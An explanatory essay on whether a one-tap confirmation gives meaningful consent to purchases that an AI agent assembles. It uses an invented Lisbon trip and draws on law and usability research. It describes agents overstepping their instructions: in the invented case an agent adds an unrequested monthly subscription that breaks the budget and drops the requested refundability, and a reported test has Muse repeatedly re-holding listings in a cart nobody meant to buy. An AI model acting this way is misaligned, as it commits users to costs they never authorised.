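# Meaningful user consent when an AI agent assembles complex transactions

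## What happens when an agent builds a purchase and asks for one tap?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task for a user by taking actions such as searching, filling in forms and paying. In online shopping, agents can now do most of what buyers used to do by hand, including finding and comparing products, filling a basket and preparing the order. Before paying, the agent usually shows the user a confirmation prompt, a screen where the user approves or refuses the proposed purchase. The prompt may cover a single item, such as a pair of shoes, or a bundle, meaning several purchases or commitments, often with different sellers, presented for one approval. With a bundle, one tap can commit the user to a flight, a hotel and a monthly subscription.

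### How widely people use shopping agents

People still make few purchases this way, but the number is climbing quickly. The best-known shopping agent of late 2026 is Muse, which Meta released in the United States in September and in the UK in November. It had topped Apple's App Store by 22 September, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* (2026). A month later, Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to the Associated Press report *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). Meta also said on its earnings call that shopping was the most common use of Muse and that purchases averaged over $200, according to *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026), which cites The Verge.

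Agents place very few orders, and estimates of their share differ. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts it at about one order in 6,150, even though more than half of shoppers used AI to choose. *Agentic BFCM* (Forter, 2026), which draws on orders across the fraud-prevention company's network of merchants, reports that the average agent order this season was $218, against $98 for a direct purchase. *美国黑五消费* (Huxiu, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, attributes a much higher share than Manic's to Forter: 0.4% of online orders, or one in 250, and 0.2% of their value. Those percentages are inconsistent with Forter's order sizes, because orders of twice the usual size should make up a larger share of value than of orders. The figures probably have different bases. By either estimate, agents place well under 1% of orders. Forter also counted 197 times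 as many agent orders in the week of Black Friday as in the 2025 peak season, mostly because there were so few in 2025.

*Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions. The payment networks in Europe are nevertheless ready. Birch reports that Visa announced live agent transactions there in July and that Mastercard has enabled all its European card issuers.

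### An invented trip to Lisbon

The following case is an invention. A user asks an agent for a Lisbon trip under €1,200, "refundable if possible". The agent comes back with this bundle:

| Item | Due now | Due later in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | €420 | – |
| Hotel, non-refundable | €540 | – |
| Car hire | €160 | – |
| Insurance | €48 | – |
| Lounge membership, first month free | €0 | 11 × €29 = €319 |
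| Total | €1,168 | €319 |

The prompt on the user's phone reads "Lisbon trip, €1,168. Confirm". €1,168 is the correct amount for today, but if nobody cancels the lounge membership, the total for the first year will be €1,487, which is €287 over the limit.

### From instruction to delivery

A purchase assembled by an agent has eight steps: instruction, search, selection, basket, confirmation prompt, authentication, payment and fulfilment. The user writes the instruction and is usually not involved again until the confirmation prompt appears.

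Even the instruction leaves the agent with choices. "Refundable if possible" does not specify how much extra the user would pay for a refundable room, and "under €1,200" does not specify whether charges that begin next month count. A good human travel agent would ask. Wahba describes a test in which Visa sent 22 personal agents to shop for a TV, a laptop and a hair appliance, 15 trips each. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion, partly because many agents did not know what to ask, such as whether the TV had to work for gaming. Agents also fill gaps from memory. According to Meta's launch release, *Introducing Muse*, Muse can act on details that a person mentioned only once, so it may rely on something the user said weeks ago and has forgotten.

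Most of the options disappear during the search. *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026) gives the most detailed account of this step, based on an instruction file that Profound, a marketing-software company, says it extracted from Muse in September. Under those instructions, Muse's browser looks at no more than three merchant sites per request by default, alongside a search of Meta's own catalogue. Profound also ran 50 prompts through a single account. On a typical prompt, the catalogue returned about 60 products from 30 merchants, the browser found four products at two merchants, and the user saw six products in total. Profound sells tools to brands that worry about this kind of filtering, and it cautions that the file may have changed since. The file also covers retail goods, and a hotel search may follow other rules. But some cut-off is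 unavoidable, since no agent will open every hotel page in Lisbon, and a user who sees only the result cannot tell where the cut-off fell.

When the agent then selects products, according to Rijo, the same file has Muse drop listings that are unusually cheap or expensive for the product and fill its top five places from well-known merchants. Many shoppers would agree with both rules if they knew about them. Page layout can also influence the agent's choice unintentionally. Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar* records a warning from Ginny Fahs, the organisation's head of product research, who cited studies in which an item's position on the page swayed the agent.

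In the Lisbon case, the user loses the refund at this step. The bundle leaves only €32 of the budget unspent, so a noticeably more expensive refundable room would have exceeded the limit. But the instruction didn't mention a car, and without the car hire the agent could have spent up to about €730 on the hotel. A refundable room may or may not have been available at that price. The user can't tell from the prompt, or even learn from it that there was a trade-off between the car and the refund.

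An agent fills the basket either by receiving a checkout from the store through a shared protocol or by using the store's web pages as a person would. Forter found that 80% of agent orders in the week of Black Friday went through ordinary store pages. On those pages the agent has to accept or decline any insurance offers and free trials, and the lounge membership could easily have entered the bundle this way. Some actions at this stage also take effect immediately. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Repeatedly Put The RealReal Listings Back in a Cart* (2026) describes a test in which Mia Sato of The Verge had Muse put ten second-hand listings in a cart. Muse put them back in the cart each time the 20-minute holds ran out, so other shoppers could not buy them for hours. Sato never meant to buy anything and no purchase took place, so a purchase prompt would not have caught this.

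Software also determines which actions reach the user. In Muse, a separate system called Sentinel allows an action, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Purchases go to the user. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send emails* explains that "low-risk" tasks can go ahead without approval.

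The user rejoins the process at the confirmation prompt and has a lot to catch up on. Stripe, the payments company whose Link wallet Muse can use, says the user approves "the transaction total" in the chat. The real screen may well list more, but a total alone is a poor summary of a purchase. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) gives the example of shoes in the wrong size, which cost the same as shoes in the right one. A Muse user can also open the browser session or read an activity log. A determined user can then see which sites the agent visited, but not the hotels listed on sites it didn't visit.

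Authentication checks that the person approving the purchase is who they claim to be. Often it takes only a fingerprint, though EU law generally requires two independent factors, known as strong customer authentication. Payment then happens in the background. At the million or so businesses that accept Link, Muse pays with the method the user has saved in Link. Elsewhere, Stripe says that Link issues a single-use virtual card for the approved purchase and that Muse never receives the underlying payment details.

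Fulfilment can last much longer than the earlier stages. The airline, hotel, car-hire firm and insurer each deliver under their own terms, and in the second month the lounge company starts charging €29 without another tap. Few users would guess that the payment route can affect whether this charge goes through. It would presumably fail on a single-use card but could succeed every month on a saved card.

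### How much the user hands over

The Lisbon purchase is an example of bundle approval, which lies between two other arrangements. In plain assistance, the agent searches and recommends, and the user buys from each seller, opening its page and seeing its terms. In bundle approval, the agent does everything except pay, and the user accepts or rejects the whole bundle. Under standing instructions, the user decides beforehand what the agent may buy and for how much, and sees no prompt at the time of purchase. These instructions are sometimes given in a signed mandate, a recorded instruction that lets the agent pay within stated limits.

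Muse belongs in the middle group. GeekRadar reports that Meta requires a separate approval for each purchase, even when the user has already connected the store and saved a card. Under a strict reading of that rule, the Lisbon trip could require five approvals, one per seller. A travel site that sold the same trip as a package might need only one. Shoppers can already approve a bundle from one seller in a single step. Wahba mentions Target customers who describe an occasion to ChatGPT and buy the suggested products in one checkout. Meanwhile, payment products are moving towards standing instructions. OpenAI's Wallet, unveiled in November 2026, lets agents complete a payment within limits that the customer sets. Drecksler reports in *Stripe introduces Link, a consumer digital wallet* that Stripe plans to let users set spending limits or allow agents to act without approval.

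Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, divides delegation more finely, into four levels. At the lowest, the agent assists and a human confirms. At the second, it automates low-risk routine tasks, such as renewing a subscription. At the third, it buys on the user's behalf under an authority that others can verify. At the highest, it orchestrates a whole chain of services. The Lisbon case has features of both the highest and the lowest levels, because the agent orchestrates across services but also waits for an explicit yes. A confirmation prompt is therefore poor evidence that the user has delegated only a little.

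### The four jobs of the tap

A tap on "Confirm" may have to do four different jobs, and it can succeed at one while failing at another.

Identity is the easiest thing to prove. A fingerprint is good evidence that the phone's owner was present, but it doesn't show what the owner looked at.

The tap may also authorise payment, which in law means giving the payer's permission for a particular payment or set of payments. The Lisbon user saw €1,168 and approved it, so permission for that amount looks clear enough. It is much harder to argue that the same tap permitted eleven later payments of €29, which appeared nowhere on the screen.

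The purchase can also involve as many as five contracts, each with its own rules on cancellation and refunds. Rida explains that under European law an agent has no legal personality and cannot be a party to a contract. Its click binds the user only if it acted within the authority the user gave it, and if the user had information before the contract and a chance to review and correct the order. An approval request that reads "Lisbon trip, €1,168" gives the user very little to review.

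The remaining job is to check the agent's work by comparing the proposal with the instruction and refusing if they do not match. This is what people generally mean by a human in control, and it is the job the industry has built the least to support. Birch wants merchants to be able to verify which agent is ordering, for whom it acts, and whether that person actually told it to. A merchant could verify all three for the Lisbon user, who would still have a hotel booking with no refund. The Consumer Reports webinar described much the same gap from the buyer's side, noting that companies can log identity and consent but that nobody has yet formally defined or measured an agent's loyalty to its user.

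The tap also doesn't show whether the user checked anything. Suppose one user opens every item, reads the hotel's cancellation terms, notices the membership and decides that the trip is worth it anyway. Another is rubber-stamping, which means approving without examining the proposal closely enough to notice a reason to refuse. The payment company receives the same approval from both.

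## What makes a "yes" count as consent?

Uninformative approvals were a problem in hospitals long before they were a problem on phones. A signature doesn't show whether a patient thought hard about an operation or signed whatever the nurse handed over, and staff sometimes call the routine "consenting the patient". In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, the bioethicists Faden and Beauchamp (1986) argue that people use "informed consent" for two quite different things, a decision by the patient and compliance with a procedure.

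### Authorising something and satisfying the rules

Faden and Beauchamp say a patient gives an "autonomous authorisation" by intentionally authorising a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by other people. They require substantial rather than full understanding so that real patients can meet the standard. They call an approval "effective consent" whenever it meets the institution's rules.

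A person can give autonomous authorisation without effective consent, and vice versa. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, a well-informed 19-year-old who decides to donate a kidney to her injured twin in a state where nobody under 21 can consent to surgery. Carol has autonomously authorised the operation, but her consent is not effective. Conversely, they cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the actual patient did not.

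A person who authorises an act must also understand that they are lending their authority to someone else and taking on some responsibility for the result. A child who submits to a headteacher's punishment goes along with it but has not authorised it. A user who taps "Confirm" only to make a stopped agent continue may be doing something closer to submitting.

On this account, understanding doesn't always require disclosure. A surgeon who needs an operation may already know enough about it, and a regular visitor to Lisbon might already know a hotel's terms. But the user of a shopping agent usually learns which hotel, insurer or lounge company the agent has picked only when the confirmation prompt appears, so their understanding of a bundle depends heavily on what the screen shows.

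Institutions can enforce rules much more easily than they can check what people are thinking, so Faden and Beauchamp use autonomous authorisation as a benchmark for the rules. They compare sets of rules rather than requiring a fixed share of approvals, such as 70% or 80%, to be genuine. Other things being equal, the better set produces more genuine authorisations, rejects fewer of them and accepts fewer approvals that are not genuine. One-tap approval probably accepts many that are not genuine. A twelve-screen prompt could produce fewer genuine authorisations and turn more of them away, because some people who wanted the trip would give up halfway.

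This standard should be applied to shopping with caution. Faden and Beauchamp accept that informed consent could be stretched to cover appliance repairs or "hiring an agent", but they reserve the term for medicine and research, where it developed. Even for clinical research, *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) challenges the idea that consent is valid only when it is an autonomous authorisation. If the standard may be too strict there, it would be odd to apply it in full to a €48 insurance policy.

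### Consent to the use of personal data

EU data-protection law turns several of these ideas into legal requirements. Article 4 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. The definition applies to the processing of personal data and does not determine whether a hotel booking is valid, but it is a useful model because data regulators have spent years dealing with single buttons that cover many permissions.

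A tap on "Confirm" easily counts as an affirmative action, but whether it is specific is more doubtful. When a written declaration also deals with other matters, Article 7 requires the request for consent to be clearly distinguishable from them and in plain language. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, also stresses granularity, meaning that people can agree to one purpose and refuse another. ISW Legal's *Conditions for consent* states that bundled consent does not count. By that standard, a tap on "Lisbon trip, €1,168" would be a poor way to agree to five separate things.

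To judge whether consent is freely given, regulators look at what happens to people who refuse. For large platforms that make users either consent to data processing or pay, the EDPB (2024) told companies to examine whether refusal would harm the user, whether the platform has much more power than the user, and whether access to the service depends on consent to processing that the contract doesn't need. The last test carries over well to bundles. If a user booking a trip to Lisbon can refuse an unnecessary lounge membership only by rejecting the flight and hotel too, their agreement to the membership isn't very free.

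The GDPR also requires companies to be able to show that the person consented, and to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. The withdrawal rule fits purchases less well, because a user can cancel next month's lounge fee but not a flight that has already left.

### Contract law and terms nobody read

Contract law is far less demanding. Under the objective theory of contract, a person who appears to accept an offer has accepted it, whatever they privately thought. This lets the other side rely on a signature. Otherwise, any customer could escape a bad deal by claiming not to have read the terms. Customers rarely read standard terms, so courts need some account of what those customers have agreed to.

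Karl Llewellyn, who drafted much of America's sales law, gave the classic account of consent to standard-form contracts. *Standard-Form Contracting in the Electronic Age* (Hillman and Rachlinski, 2002) quotes and broadly supports it. According to Llewellyn, buyers specifically agree to the few "dickered" terms (those they bargained over) and to the broad type of transaction. They give only "blanket assent" to everything else on the form. Blanket assent covers unread terms only if they are not unreasonable or indecent and do not undercut the reasonable meaning of the dickered terms.

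Llewellyn's case for this was largely practical. Businesses compete for customers and know better than judges which terms suit their trade, and courts can strike out clauses that go too far. Hillman and Rachlinski agree that courts must do some policing, because buyers concentrate on a few features such as price, which tempts firms to offer an attractive price and recover the money through one-sided terms that few people notice.

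Margaret Jane Radin thinks Llewellyn's theory no longer fits the contracts that courts apply it to. In *Of Priors and Disconnects* (2014), she argues that enforcing a contract is state coercion, usually justified on the grounds that the person being coerced voluntarily agreed to an exchange. Mass-market fine print stretches that justification too far. A duty to read may have made sense among traders who shared a language and a culture, but it makes little sense when firms know that customers won't read the terms and wouldn't understand them if they did.

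Radin also finds Llewellyn's safeguard hard to apply. Llewellyn had in mind cases such as an insurance policy that covers "burglary" and then defines the word so narrowly that most burglaries are excluded. A harder case is a nursing home's form that excludes all liability for negligence. The clause looks like a side issue, but it may weaken the home's incentive to be careful and so change what the family is buying.

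Ben-Shahar's *Regulation Through Boilerplate*, a review that defends standard terms, sums up Radin's view as a claim that fine print deserves the legal fate of junk mail. Radin's own position is milder. In a reply to another reviewer, Michelle Boardman, she denies ever demanding consent to each clause and accepts that many imperfect contracts are close enough to real agreement. The disagreement is partly about facts. Boardman believes that customers knowingly accept unread terms on the understanding that the terms won't differ much from what they expect. Radin replies that nobody has shown this to be generally true and that researchers would have to check it market by market.

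In the Lisbon case, even Llewellyn's permissive theory would not extend blanket assent to the lounge membership. Blanket assent would cover the hotel's check-in hours or the airline's rules on lost luggage, but a buyer has to agree specifically to the type of transaction, and a rolling subscription is a different type from a trip. The membership is also close to clauses that bind people who never knew about them, which Radin gives as an example of terms that nobody could justify enforcing.

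The missing refund is more awkward because refundability was a dickered term, but the user raised it only with the agent and the hotel never heard about it. From the hotel's side, a customer's software picked a non-refundable room and paid for it. In *When AI Clicks "Pay"*, the law firm Sheppard Mullin similarly asks whether a user has agreed to terms if an agent clicks "I agree" on a site the user has never visited. The firm suggests that merchants make sure a human is agreeing, or that the user has expressly authorised the agent to accept terms. The older defences of the duty to read at least relied on the customer having the form in front of them.

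### What the user authorised the agent to do

Agency law covers people who act for someone else, known as the principal. It separates the user's dealings with the agent from the user's dealings with the hotel. An AI agent is not a legal person, so the rules apply to it only indirectly, as a way of deciding when its actions bind the user. They are still the best-developed rules on acting under someone else's instructions.

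Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants the action taken. For software, one can ask what a competent human travel agent would have concluded from the same instruction. Agents have a duty to stay within their actual authority and to follow lawful instructions.

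Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal may have to honour a purchase that went beyond their instructions if their own words or conduct led the seller to reasonably believe that the agent had permission. A human agent who exceeds a budget can therefore wrong the principal and still bind them to the purchase. Who has to pay is a separate question from whether the user consented.

The principal can revoke the agent's authority by telling the agent. Authority also lapses when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree. For example, a human travel agent would be unlikely to assume that a client who came home from Lisbon in May still wanted to pay for an airport lounge in November.

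### Approving work that has already gone wrong

A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The act then binds the principal as if the agent had been authorised from the start. The Lisbon user's tap gives new authority rather than ratifying a purchase, because the agent hasn't bought anything yet. But the user is still in a position much like a ratifying principal's, because someone else has finished the work, may have departed from the instructions, and is now asking for approval.

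Ratification generally requires knowledge of the material facts. In *Ratification*, Deborah DeMott, who was the Reporter for the Restatement, explains that a principal can give advance authority in general terms, without considering each deal, but must know all the material facts and approve something specific in order to ratify. The US Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, also titled *Ratification*, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of the relevant events. Under the California Civil Code, a principal who ratified with imperfect knowledge of the material facts can rescind the ratification.

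Courts apply this quite generously to principals. In *Martin v. Hickman* (1897), a principal received and sold goods before learning that an agent had bought them without authority. The Arkansas Supreme Court held that taking the benefit was not enough for ratification. DeMott describes a more recent case, *Siener v. Zeff*, in which a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers, and the other driver's insurer argued that accepting this payment ratified the settlement. The court refused to find ratification without further investigation of the facts, since nothing the client signed had indicated that accepting the money would approve the settlement.

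People can also choose not to know the details of what they consent to. When an agent needs consent to a conflict of interest, the American Law Institute requires the agent to disclose the material facts unless the principal has indicated that they don't wish to know them. A user who writes "I don't care about the details, just book it" has made roughly that choice, but a user who taps on a summary without realising that it omits a subscription has not.

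So the tap can excuse a departure from the instructions only if the user knew about it or knowingly left it unexamined. Tapping to approve "Lisbon trip, €1,168" is good evidence that the user accepted the trip and today's price, but hardly any evidence that they accepted anything else.

Later conduct can supply missing consent. According to DeMott, courts may infer consent when a principal receives and keeps the benefit of an unauthorised act, though the principal can reply that they didn't know the specifics. A user who sees the €29 charge in the second month and keeps visiting the lounge has arguably approved the membership, but a user who never noticed the charge has a good argument that they didn't approve it.

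DeMott also discusses principals who try to ratify only the parts of a deal that they like. Most legal systems don't allow this because it would hold the other party to a contract it never made. That is a good reason to stop a user from accepting a room while rejecting its price, but not to tie the flight to the lounge membership, since dropping the lounge doesn't change the airline's contract. A package from a single seller at a single price may be different.

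### Hiring an agent so as not to look

A defender of one-tap approval could reply that people use an agent to avoid studying the details, just as they pay a travel agent to avoid reading hotel terms. Deciding to hand over the details can itself be an informed, intentional and free choice, and Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient could autonomously authorise a doctor to make every treatment decision. They also say it makes no difference who came up with the proposal. On this view, the user consented when writing the instruction. Requiring them to study each item at checkout would override their decision about how to spend their time, and it would be hardest on people who find forms difficult, who have the most to gain from delegating.

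Much of this is right, and it explains why nobody needs to approve the choice of aisle seat and why a long list of details wouldn't necessarily improve the consent. But a delegation covers only what the user delegated, and applying that limit gives different results for the hotel and the lounge.

Delegation may well cover the non-refundable hotel room, depending on which rooms were available. "Refundable if possible" leaves some judgement to the agent, and if every refundable room would have broken the €1,200 limit, choosing a non-refundable one was reasonable. But if a refundable room would have fit the budget without the car, the choice is much harder to defend, because the user stated a preference about refunds and none about cars.

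Almost no reading of the user's instruction covers the lounge membership. Arranging a trip doesn't include buying a subscription that outlasts it, and €319 in later charges takes the first-year cost over the limit. A broader instruction, such as "spend what you need to make travelling comfortable", might have covered it, but the agent would still have to use its judgement on the user's behalf. If the lounge company paid the agent's provider a commission, a human agent in the same position would have to disclose it for the client's consent to be valid, because the American Law Institute says agents owe a duty of loyalty and may not take such benefits without informed consent.

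The delegation argument also leaves the purpose of the tap unclear. If the instruction already contained all the consent the agent needed, the tap adds only proof of identity. For the tap to give the user control, the screen has to show whatever the instruction did not settle. For Lisbon, that would be only the lost refund, the added car and the membership.

### Six working conditions

Contract law alone won't produce a good test of oversight, because it can bind people who have overseen nothing. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of thirty experts and warns against treating a person who is nominally "in the loop" as real oversight. It argues that the overseer needs the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, the authority to act, and procedures for challenging and correcting what went wrong. Together with data-protection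 law, agency law and the theories of consent, this suggests six conditions for meaningful approval.

| Condition | What it requires | The Lisbon prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Material facts shown | The screen shows every fact that would reasonably affect the user's decision | Omits the lost refund and the €29 a month |
| Understood | The user grasps what they are committing to | Likely for today's price, impossible for the membership |
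| Separable | The user can accept one commitment without another | One button for five contracts |
| Refusable | Saying no carries no unnecessary penalty | Refusing the lounge means giving up the whole trip |
| Within scope | The purchase fits the instruction, or the user knowingly approves the departure | Flight yes, hotel uncertain, lounge no |
| Revocable | The user can stop anything that has not happened yet as easily as they agreed to it | No sign of how to cancel the lounge |

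The definition of a material fact comes from the Restatement's rule on disclosure, and it keeps the list of such facts short. Which facts are material also depends on the user's instruction. The fact that a room is non-refundable is material to someone who asked for a refundable one, but may not matter to someone who wrote "cheapest room, I'm definitely going".

Separability and refusability overlap in the Lisbon prompt, but an agent could offer one without the other. It could put a separate switch beside each item and still make refusal burdensome, for example by restarting the whole search whenever the user turned one off. One tap is enough for separability if the user can first remove the parts they don't want.

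The right to revoke consent has to be narrower than under the GDPR, because the airline and the hotel have made commitments too. It applies to permissions that continue after the user approves the transaction, such as a subscription or an agent's access to a saved card. If a purchase is final, that is one of the material facts.

A purchase can fail several of these conditions and still bind the user to the seller, so the conditions measure the quality of the approval, not whether a contract exists. An outside checker can assess five of the six largely from the instruction, the screen and the cancellation process. To assess the sixth, understanding, the checker would have to ask users what they thought they had bought, because a tap doesn't record what they understood.

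## Do people read what they are asked to approve?

Researchers have observed how people respond to software licences, app permissions, cookie banners and browser warnings, and have sometimes questioned them afterwards. Most people decided without reading much. The main exception was browser warnings about dangerous websites, which most users heeded.

### Contract terms that shoppers don't open

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement. Most of those who opened it read no more than a small part.

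Their 2009 working paper of the same title gives more detail, from a slightly smaller sample. Visitors opened a licence on 55 of 120,545 visits to software retailers, and half of those visitors left it within 29 seconds, although reading a typical licence in full would have taken eight to ten minutes. Even among visits that reached the checkout, only about one in 1,000 included a look at the licence. The researchers left out shops that made buyers click "I agree" next to the terms, so these figures show how often people look at terms when they don't have to.

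Some economists have argued that low readership needn't matter, because a seller who can't tell careful customers from careless ones has to offer everyone decent terms, so a few readers protect the rest. In one well-known illustration of this "informed minority" argument, the minority has to be 20% to 30% of buyers, more than a hundred times the share Bakos and colleagues found. The argument is weaker still for bundles, because other guests may have read the Lisbon hotel's terms, but nobody else will see the combination of purchases the agent put together for this user.

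### Android permissions

In 2011, anyone installing an Android app first saw a list of the permissions it requested, such as access to contacts or text messages. They could accept the whole list or cancel the installation, much as the Lisbon user can accept or reject the whole trip. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones.

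In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The share was similar in the observed group. Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could classify, four looked at the permissions, ten didn't look but knew about them, and ten didn't know the page listed any. One of them said, "I don't ever pay attention. I just accept and download it."

Fewer people understood the permissions than paid attention to them. Survey respondents answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only eight out of 302 got all three right. Large category headings seem to have misled some of them. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money". Thirty respondents correctly said that it let an app make calls, but 27 thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card.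 A user could likewise reasonably assume that everything under the heading "Lisbon trip" belongs to the trip.

These people cared about what they installed, but most looked for signs of trouble somewhere other than the approval screen. In the observed group, 22 out of 25 read other users' reviews first, and a fifth could describe a time they had cancelled an installation because of permissions.

### Cookie banners

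For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the websites they visited. Each participant answered 32 pop-ups, covering eight designs. In 93% of cases, participants never went beyond the pop-up's first page. Only 17 of the 1,280 answers, or 1.3%, agreed to some purposes or companies and not others. When a pop-up included a scrollable list, people ignored it more than two-thirds of the time.

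Participants did use the buttons on the first page. About a third of all answers were "reject all", and removing that button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Adding more detailed controls to the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The participants were mostly young and well educated, and the researchers had told them to answer according to their preferences, so they may have taken more care than people usually do.

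Utz and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, avoided that problem by testing 82,890 real visitors to a German shopping site over about four months. One of their three experiments compared notices that had every box already ticked with notices that left the optional boxes empty. About 30% of mobile visitors and 10% of desktop visitors accepted everything when the boxes were already ticked, compared with fewer than 0.1% of visitors when the optional boxes were empty. Most of the people who accepted the ticked boxes can't have strongly wanted to share their data, or more visitors would have ticked the boxes themselves.

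Many visitors responded only because the notice was in their way. When it was in the bottom-left corner, 37% of visitors responded, compared with 3% when it was a bar across the top, probably because the corner notice covered the text and the bar covered the logo. The median response time was four to eight seconds, depending on the design. Most visitors to this site stay for less than ten seconds anyway, so response rates were low partly because some people were about to leave.

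People who accept cookies quickly may still care what they agree to, judging by an experiment with 150 university students in two countries (Machuletz and Böhme, 2019, *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*). Students who saw a highlighted "select all" button agreed to more purposes, were worse at remembering what they had agreed to, and regretted their choice more. Their regret weakens the argument that quick acceptance is fine because people reasonably don't care about cookies.

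The Lisbon lounge membership is like a pre-ticked box, because the agent has added it to the bundle and the user has to act to remove it. Judging by the cookie evidence, many users would leave it in, including many who would never have added it themselves.

### How attention fades

People also pay less attention to a prompt the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) reports this effect in brain scans. Activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time a person saw the same security warning and kept falling with further viewings. The drop was much smaller when the warning changed its appearance.

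For a later, longer study, *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), the same group (Vance, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues) scanned participants and tracked their eyes over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined over the week but partly recovered between days. In a separate three-week field experiment, people installing apps on their own phones heeded permission warnings less and less. Warnings that changed in appearance lost less of their effect.

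In a study by Felt and colleagues, three of the ten participants who knew about Android's permissions but didn't look at them said they used to. One woman had worried about apps that requested her location, but so many did that she gradually stopped minding.

Habituation seems to carry over from one kind of prompt to another. This makes it matter more for shopping agents, because a user could be tired of confirmation prompts before seeing their first bundle. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it without thinking. Polite wording and button labels that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to consent. Böhme and Köpsell suggest that years of having to accept licence agreements before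 using software had taught people to accept anything similar.

That explanation is inferred from people's behaviour, since the experiment didn't vary how many licences they had seen before. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested the carry-over more directly and found that people used to a frequent, harmless notification also paid less attention to a security warning that appeared only once. Two of the Android users who had never looked at the permissions gave a simpler version of the same explanation, saying that they had taken the page for legal terms and didn't read legal terms.

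A bundle prompt with a short summary and a large "Confirm" button looks like many screens that people already tap through every day. Agents add more of these screens. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents and found that four relied at least partly on frequent approval requests.

### Warnings that people heeded

The best evidence that prompts can work comes from web browsers. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used Firefox and Chrome data on more than 25 million warnings shown during normal browsing. It measured how often people clicked through, which means dismissing the warning and going on to the site.

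| Warning | Firefox users who clicked through | Chrome users who clicked through |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (the site may be a fake that steals passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate (the browser can't verify the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people therefore obeyed five of the six warnings. The data came from users who had agreed to share it, and the Firefox certificate figure came from people testing early versions of the browser. Neither group seems likely to be unusually cautious, and Akhawe and Felt suspected that such volunteers would click through warnings more often than the average user.

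Unlike cookie banners and permission lists, these warnings filled the whole page, stopped the user from going further, and were designed to encourage people to leave. They were also rare. Almost every malware or phishing warning pointed to a real danger, whereas certificate warnings often appeared because a harmless site had set up its server badly. Someone who has clicked through several false alarms has reason to expect that the next warning will be false too.

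It is harder to explain why Chrome users dismissed certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox users. Firefox could remember which sites a user had accepted, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit, so Chrome users may have seen more repeats and grown tired of them. Chrome also blocked some sensitive sites outright when their certificates failed. People would probably have been cautious on those sites, but the figures count only warnings that users could dismiss. Akhawe and Felt estimate that leaving out those warnings could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. Firefox's warning was also more alarming, with a picture of a policeman.

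Extra clicks probably don't explain why Firefox users dismissed certificate warnings less often than Chrome users. Firefox required three clicks to get past a certificate warning and Chrome required one. But Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to Firefox's one, and Chrome users still dismissed those more often. Of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks on a certificate warning, 84% made the third. People seem to decide once and then click as many times as they have to, so adding an "Are you sure?" screen may do little to make approval more thoughtful.

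The timings also suggest fatigue. Among Chrome users who dismissed a certificate warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. Users clicked through the most common type of certificate error faster and more often than expired-certificate errors (82% of the time against 57%).

Earlier laboratory studies had found much higher click-through rates for certificate warnings. In one, over 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Experiments on shopping agents could likewise overstate how readily people approve purchases if participants spend pretend money on the bundles they approve.

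### Is it rational not to read?

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people who ignore security advice are often making a sensible choice. Following the advice takes every user time, but it saves money only for the few who would otherwise have been harmed. Herley calculated that if users spent a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of phishing, the time spent would be worth about a hundred times as much as all the money lost to phishing.

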